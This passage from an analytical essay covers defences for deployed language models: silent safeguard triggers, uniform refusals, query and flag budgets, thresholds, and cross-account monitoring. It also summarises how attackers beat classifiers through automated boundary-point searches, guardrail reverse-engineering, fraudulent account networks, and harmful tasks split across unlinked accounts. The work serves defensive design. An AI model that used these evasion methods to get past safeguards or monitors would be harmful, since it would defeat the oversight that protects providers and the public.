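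Random checks can meet this standard because the random selection serves as the key. The provider can publish the share of requests it checks, and an attacker still can't predict which ones. Delayed action can largely meet it too. Riot has explained publicly why it delays bans, but a cheat developer who has read the explanation still has to open new accounts and wait.

Giving weaker or incomplete answers depends more on secrecy. Once attackers know that a service does this, they can test its answers or compare them with another model's. If these checks take little effort, most of the protection disappears. So a developer should evaluate every hidden trigger against an attacker who knows the whole design but not the individual verdicts or random selections.

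Secrecy can also hide a safeguard's faults from its developer. Users complain when a visible classifier blocks too much, and outside researchers can report it if it blocks too little. But if a hidden trigger stops working, users may see no change. The developer has to regularly send test requests that should raise a flag and check the logs to confirm that they do.

### Whether a hidden trigger deceives users

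According to Goldman, critics of Anthropic's original policy felt that a tool should either do what someone asks or make clear that it won't. Nathan Lambert, who works on openly available models, called it "appalling" to lose access in an "under the table" way. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported concern about the effect on academic research, particularly because of the secrecy. The LessWrong commentary *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* accepted that Anthropic had legitimate reasons to restrict this work but called the concealment a serious mistake.

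Anthropic had disclosed the policy in its system card, but this didn't satisfy the critics, because a general warning doesn't help customers decide whether to trust a particular answer.

Concealing a safeguard poses a practical risk to research as well as an ethical one. In Anthropic's Terminal-Bench tests, 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts triggered a safeguard and continued on Opus 4.8. Fable 5 scored 84.3%, compared with 88% for Mythos 5. Because the switch was visible, Anthropic could explain that some of the work came from another model. If the switch had been hidden, an outside researcher would have credited the whole score to Fable 5.

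Concealing that a safeguard has fired can mislead legitimate users as well as attackers. Suppose a security engineer asks for a list of weaknesses in her company's network, and the model silently leaves out the most serious one because it is the most dangerous. She may conclude that the network is safe, whereas an open refusal would have sent her to another source. A defender of hidden triggers can reply that a provider owes no candour to someone seeking a weapon, and that a warning would help that person try again, but this reply would be strong only if the safeguard affected attackers alone.

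The honesty objection is much weaker against a silent flag that leaves the answer unchanged. The user gets what they asked for, and the provider can state in its terms that it reviews conversations and may act later. Honest users still risk losing an account over a flag they had no chance to challenge, so the provider should give them a way to appeal.

When a single answer could cause harm, a provider can withhold the dangerous detail and say that the answer is incomplete, without revealing which safeguard fired. This no longer conceals that a safeguard fired, so an attacker learns that the request did not fully succeed. But the security engineer also learns that she has to look elsewhere for the rest.

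## Limiting queries and acting on repeated flags

Even if every refusal looks the same, an attacker can usually tell whether a request was answered or blocked. In February 2026, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reported that an automated search using only this signal had beaten two deployed classifiers on accounts exempt from bans. The search took about 660,000 queries (\$330) to beat Anthropic's classifier and about 800,000 (\$210) to beat OpenAI's. In *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-Engineering Attack*, Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025) approximated the guardrails of three commercial systems from the systems' decisions, with a rule matching rate above 0.92 and less than \$85 in API costs.

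These query prices won't deter many attackers. A provider can instead set a query budget, which limits how many requests, or flagged requests, a user may make before losing some or all access. AISI notes that repeated flags on a standard account would probably have led to a ban.

### Why budgets and uniform refusals need each other

In the earlier example with three independent layers that each let through 1% of attempts, a search takes an average of 300 attempts if the attacker can tell which layer blocked each one, 10,100 if only output blocks are distinguishable, and 1,000,000 if all blocks look alike. The table shows the chance that each search succeeds within a given number of attempts.

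| Queries allowed | Every layer identifiable | Only output blocks stand out | All blocks look alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8% | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 99.7% | 9% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | 63% | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 63% |

When all refusals look the same, a limit of 10,000 queries stops 99% of searches and is well above what most honest customers need. If every refusal revealed which layer blocked the request, the provider would have to lower the limit to about 44 queries for the same protection, which would make the service useless for most customers.

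Uniform refusals also offer weak protection without a query budget. At the price AISI paid per query against Anthropic's classifier, a million attempts would cost \$500, and attackers who learn from their failures may need far fewer.

### Setting a flag threshold

A limit on flags can be much lower than a limit on requests, because honest users raise few flags. To set the flag limit, the provider needs to know how many flags an honest user raises by accident.

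Suppose a typical user sends 2,000 requests a month and the classifiers wrongly flag 0.1% of honest requests. The user can expect $\lambda = 2000 \times 0.001 = 2$ flags a month. If false flags occur independently, their number $F$ approximately follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of reaching a threshold of $T$ flags is

$$P(F \ge T) = 1 - \sum_{k=0}^{T-1} \frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^k}{k!}.$$

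For a threshold of 10, this gives about 0.005%, or some 465 people a month among 10 million such users.

The threshold determines how many accounts an attacker needs. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* says that the search raises a relatively large number of flags. If the classifier flagged half of the 660,000 queries, the attacker would have 330,000 flags to spread across accounts. Keeping each account below the threshold, at nine flags each, would take about 37,000 accounts.

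| Flags that trigger action | Honest users affected each month | Accounts the search needs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.2 million | 165,000 |
| 5 | 530,000 | 82,500 |
| 7 | 45,000 | 55,000 |
| 10 | 465 | 37,000 |
| 15 | fewer than 1 | 24,000 |

Lowering the threshold from 10 to 5 roughly doubles the number of accounts an attacker needs, but it affects more than 1,000 times as many honest users. Raising it from 10 to 15 spares nearly all of the 465 people, but an attacker then needs about a third fewer accounts.

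Reaching the threshold shouldn't lead to an automatic ban. If 100 attackers also reached 10 flags in a month, 82% of the users who reached the threshold would be honest. Reviewing each of the 565 cases for five minutes would take about 47 hours a month, so a provider of this size could have a person check them all.

#### Users who raise more flags than average

The calculation assumes everyone has the same false-flag rate. The pharmacology student asks about venoms and poisons all month, so the classifiers might wrongly flag 1% of her requests. She would then expect 20 flags, and her chance of reaching 10 would be 99.5%. If just 1% of the 10 million users resemble her, the threshold affects nearly 100,000 honest people instead of 465. The provider should therefore measure the false-flag rate separately for groups such as biology students and security engineers.

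False flags also come in bursts. If a stored document triggers the input classifier, every message in the conversation may raise a flag, and a user could reach 10 in a few minutes. The provider can count all the flags in one conversation as one, but an attacker could then make hundreds of attempts in that conversation. To prevent this, the provider can end a conversation after several flags.

#### How long to remember a flag

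An attacker needs the 37,000 accounts only to finish within a month. If every count resets to zero on the first of each month, an attacker willing to wait a year can reuse the same accounts and needs only about 3,100.

A yearly limit makes this harder. An honest user averages 24 flags a year and has about a 0.004% chance of reaching 46. The attacker can raise only 45 flags per account in a year, instead of 108 under the monthly limit, and needs about 7,300 accounts. A longer period separates attackers from honest users better because the random variation in an honest user's count grows more slowly than the count itself. The provider would have to store each account's flag count for a year, but not the requests.

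### What to count

A budget can count requests or flags, within one account or across several.

| Limit | Where it helps | How attackers get around it | Honest users most affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per account | searches that raise few flags | more accounts | heavy users |
| Flags per account | searches with many failures | more accounts, or requests that raise no flags | people who work on sensitive subjects |
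| Flags across linked accounts | searches spread over many accounts | accounts the provider can't link | people who share a network or payment card |

The AISI search would need 66 accounts under a limit of 10,000 requests a month, compared with 37,000 accounts under the limit on flags. But the limit on requests still matters if an attacker finds a way to learn from requests that the classifiers don't flag.

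A provider could also limit the share of an account's requests that raise flags, which would be fairer to heavy users. However, an attacker can lower that share by adding harmless requests. Under a limit of 1%, someone who raises 330,000 flags has to send 33 million requests in total. At the price AISI paid per query against Anthropic's classifier, the extra requests would raise the cost of the attack from \$330 to \$16,500. A reseller can avoid that added cost by mixing the attack with its ordinary customers' traffic.

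#### Keeping the budget from revealing the layer

If only some blocks count towards a user's limit, the limit can reveal which safeguard fired even when every refusal looks the same. Suppose classifier flags count but model refusals don't, and the service shows users how many warnings they have left. If the number drops after a refusal, a classifier blocked the request. Even without the counter, if 10 flags would close an account and it stays open after 10 refusals, at least some of them came from the model.

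The provider can avoid this by counting every block equally, but then honest users will reach the limit sooner. If the model wrongly refuses another 0.2% of requests, an honest user will average six blocks a month instead of two, and the threshold has to rise from 10 to about 18 to keep a similar chance of acting against that user by mistake. The provider can instead count only classifier flags, hide the count and act after a varying delay, as game companies do with bans.

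### Stopping attackers without cutting off honest users

*Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn et al., 2025) studied this trade-off with an online game run by the security company Lakera. Players try to get a language model to reveal a password, and the defences get stronger as they advance. The researchers collected about 280,000 attempts from players randomly assigned to different models and versions of the game.

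Some players won with a final message that got past all three defences studied: a word filter, a second model that checked the conversation, and stronger instructions to the main model. But many of these players had already triggered flags with earlier messages. Pfister and colleagues replayed the recorded messages through the defences and calculated that closing a session after three flags would have stopped 75% of these otherwise undetected attacks.

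The players hadn't faced this limit when they wrote their messages, so they had no reason to avoid flags. A real attacker might be more careful or start again in a new session. So the 75% is probably too optimistic for a limit that attackers know about.

To estimate the effect on honest users, the researchers tested 1,000 ordinary prompts and 60 legitimate ones they wrote to look suspicious, such as a request for advice on protecting a password. With GPT-4, the combined defences wrongly blocked 1.9% of the ordinary prompts and 26.3% of the suspicious-looking ones.

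The study had no recordings of long honest sessions, so it treated each message as an independent draw from these prompts. If a session has $L$ messages and each has a chance $p$ of a false flag, the chance that it stays open under a limit of $T$ flags is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{T-1}\binom{L}{k}p^k(1-p)^{L-k}.$$

With a limit of three flags, the formula gives these chances that the service wrongly closes a session.

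| Messages in the session | Ordinary prompts | Suspicious-looking prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 51% |
| 30 | 1.9% | 99% |

The same rule would hardly affect someone asking for recipes, but it would cut off nearly everyone who spent a long session asking suspicious-looking questions. Most real users would fall somewhere between the two columns, and a provider would have to measure its own traffic to find out where.

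Pfister and colleagues choose a limit by weighting security and completed honest sessions. With 40% of the weight on honest sessions, the best limit for the combined defences was two flags, even with the suspicious-looking prompts. A developer who cares more about honest users would choose a higher limit. The method makes that choice explicit. But the study covered one password game and models from 2024 or earlier, so it can't show which weights or limit are right for a service that guards against weapons questions.

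### Detecting similar queries

A flag count doesn't show what the flagged requests have in common. To protect image classifiers, researchers have tried to detect attacks by looking for similarities between queries. An attacker who wants a classifier to mislabel a picture may send tens of thousands of slightly different versions of it, especially if the classifier returns only a label.

*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) reviews the earlier detectors. One of the first compared queries from the same account, so attackers could evade it by using several accounts. A later detector, Blacklight, compared a short fingerprint of each query with fingerprints from all accounts. Other researchers then developed attacks that evaded Blacklight, and Lee and colleagues found another.

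A detector can catch more of these attacks if it also flags queries that are less similar to each other, but it will then flag more legitimate traffic, such as the thousands of nearly identical pictures a security camera sends. Lee and colleagues therefore added a second check, for a pattern over time in the classifier's scores. An attacker creates this pattern by choosing each new query based on earlier results. The camera's pictures don't depend on the classifier's results, so their scores shouldn't show it.

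In tests against four standard attacks, the new detector caught up to 100% of attack sequences with a false positive rate of at most 6%, compared with 42% for an earlier detector. It also withstood an adaptive attack designed to evade this kind of defence. The results are promising, but earlier detectors looked strong too until researchers designed new attacks against them. A 6% false positive rate would be too high for automatic bans, since it could wrongly ban 600,000 of 10 million users.

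All of this work concerns images, and similarity is a weaker clue in requests to a language model. The biology quiz app, for example, sends the same instructions with every question, so its requests look alike. Even the second check could wrongly flag a developer who is trying to find which article triggers a block, because they also change each request according to the last result. Similarity is more useful as one signal among several than as a reason to restrict an account.

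### Looking for patterns across accounts

Both AISI publications recommend batch-level monitoring, which looks for suspicious patterns across many requests instead of judging each one alone. A simple version is to count an account's flags. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026), Brown, Bhargav and colleagues built a more advanced version that compares requests from different accounts as they arrive.

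1. An ordinary monitor gives each request a suspicion score.
2. The system groups the request with similar earlier ones from any account.
3. If the request looks suspicious enough, or its group has accumulated enough suspicious requests, a language model reads the most suspicious ones together and decides whether to refuse the new request.

Most requests never reach the third step, so about 99% of traffic has almost no added delay.

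Brown and colleagues tested the system on simulated traffic that contained hacking exercises split between AI agents on separate accounts. Each agent saw only a small part of the task, so its conversation looked harmless. The table compares the system with an ordinary monitor that reads one conversation at a time. A campaign is one complete attack, and it counts as caught if the monitor refuses any of its harmful requests.

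| Honest conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Honest conversations with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | one conversation | 75% | 2.7% |
| 10 | across accounts | 81–87% | 2.4–3.1% |
| 100 | one conversation | 55% | 1.5% |
| 100 | across accounts | 66% | 1.5% |

The cross-account monitor does better in both cases, but Brown and colleagues found that its advantage narrows as honest traffic grows very large. A commercial service may have far more than 100 honest conversations for each harmful one. If it had 100,000 honest conversations per campaign and the lower pair of rates still held, the service would refuse something in more than 2,200 honest conversations for every campaign it caught. A provider might therefore use the monitor to choose cases for review, though a delayed review would not stop an attack in progress.

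The study also tested whether people could evade the monitor. Over two months, six testers used 1,159 user IDs to attack successive versions, and they could see the monitor's internal scores. The monitor was designed to detect tasks split between accounts, but it also caught ordinary attempts to get around safeguards, because testers reused variants of the same attack under new IDs. An attacker searching for a request that passes every layer is likely to leave similar traces. Brown and colleagues don't claim to have solved the problem, since a careful attacker can still hide the connection between requests.

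### When attackers can get new accounts

An individual would struggle to open 37,000 accounts, but a well-funded organisation might manage it. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect training data from Claude. One network that resold access ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, replaced those that Anthropic banned, and mixed the data-collection requests with requests from other customers.

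The accounts exchanged more than 16 million messages with Claude, or about 670 each. That is a third of what the typical user in the threshold example sends in a month, so a limit on requests per account could easily have missed them. Anthropic instead linked the accounts using evidence such as network addresses, shared payment methods and synchronised timing. It has since built tools to detect coordinated accounts and tightened verification for the education, research and start-up programmes that were most often abused.

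Identity checks make each account more expensive. If a new account costs an attacker \$5 in fees, phone numbers or stolen documents, the 37,000 accounts add about \$183,000 to a search that cost AISI \$330. A provider can also give new accounts a lower flag limit, such as three. An honest user averages 0.1 flags over their first 100 requests and has about a 0.015% chance of reaching three. An attacker who abandons each account before its third flag would need 165,000 accounts.

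#### Why better classifiers can't replace identity checks

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* examines attacks from accounts that a provider can't connect. The attacker splits a harmful task into requests that look harmless alone, sends them from different accounts and combines the answers elsewhere. Honest users make some of the same requests.

The researchers built 91 such tasks and collected 11,393 honest requests for the same pieces of information or code. They allowed each defence to block at most 1% of these honest requests and 0.5% of unrelated ones. None of the ten policies they tested stopped the attacks within those limits.

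One policy had perfect information about which piece of a task each request provided, which is unrealistic. Tracking these pieces across all users stopped every attack but blocked at least 22% of the matching honest requests. Tracking them separately for each account blocked no honest requests but stopped none of the attacks from new accounts. A hypothetical defence with information about who would combine the answers could stop every attack without blocking any honest requests. The policy therefore lacked information about who was working together, which a better understanding of the requests could not provide.

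Being stricter with new accounts helps if most honest users have established ones. In the paper's most favourable case, an ideal defence could stop every single-attempt attack by blocking about 0.8% of the matching honest requests. If the honest requests also came from new accounts, it had to block 17.5%. But even in the favourable case, attacks succeeded 37% of the time with two attempts and 92% with sixteen.

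The paper suggests reliable identity links, payment, reputation and privacy-preserving credentials as remedies. Such a credential could show that someone has only one account without revealing their name. All four remedies make access harder for some honest people, and attackers may still buy or borrow other people's identities.

### Shared accounts and privacy

If a company gives 200 employees access through one account and each employee sends 2,000 requests a month, the account sends 400,000 requests a month. At a false-flag rate of 0.1%, it raises about 400 false flags a month. A threshold of 10 flags would close the account on the first day.

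Raising the threshold to 460 would prevent most mistakes, because random variation would rarely add more than 60 flags to the expected 400. But one malicious employee could then trigger about 60 flags in an average month without anyone noticing. Giving each employee a separate identifier solves this problem if the company assigns the identifiers honestly. A malicious customer could invent thousands of end users, so the provider also needs a limit for the whole account.

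Looking across accounts reduces users' privacy, because the provider has to keep some record of what people asked, including medical and legal questions, to compare today's requests with last month's. It can reduce the intrusion by storing fingerprints or suspicion scores, keeping full text only for flagged requests, and deleting all these records after a fixed period, but these steps also limit what the monitoring can find. Requiring identity documents may also deter people from asking sensitive questions, so a provider could ask for them only when a user wants a higher flag limit or access to restricted subjects.

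### Attacks that need few queries

A budget does little against an attacker who already has a nearly finished attack. In the *STACK* experiments, an attack prepared on a substitute pipeline succeeded on 33% of harmful requests against the real one. Suppose an attacker who has practised this way needs only 40 queries on the real service, and half of them raise flags. If each account is allowed nine flags, the attacker needs only three accounts to cover the 20 flags.

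Even attackers who haven't practised elsewhere may not need many attempts. In the open-ended chatbot version of the Gandalf game, players who beat the combined defences needed an average of 42 attempts with GPT-3.5 and 87 with GPT-4. These averages exclude players who gave up, and a password is much easier to recognise than a correct answer to a difficult scientific question.

The attacks in AISI's tests worked on harmful questions that the search hadn't used, so one person could find an attack and share it with others. Each recipient might then send a single request and raise no flags. The budget limits the search for an attack, but not its use once someone has found it.

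Batch-level monitoring may still help here. If many accounts start sending requests with the same unusual text, the provider can investigate even though the classifiers let the requests through. Once it identifies one successful attack, it can search its records for others and retrain the classifiers. Monitoring of this kind works best when the attack spreads widely.

The developer can test how exposed a service is by letting testers practise on a similar pipeline, then giving them 40 queries on the real one with the normal flag limits in force. A low success rate over hundreds of thousands of queries from an unpractised attacker doesn't measure that exposure.
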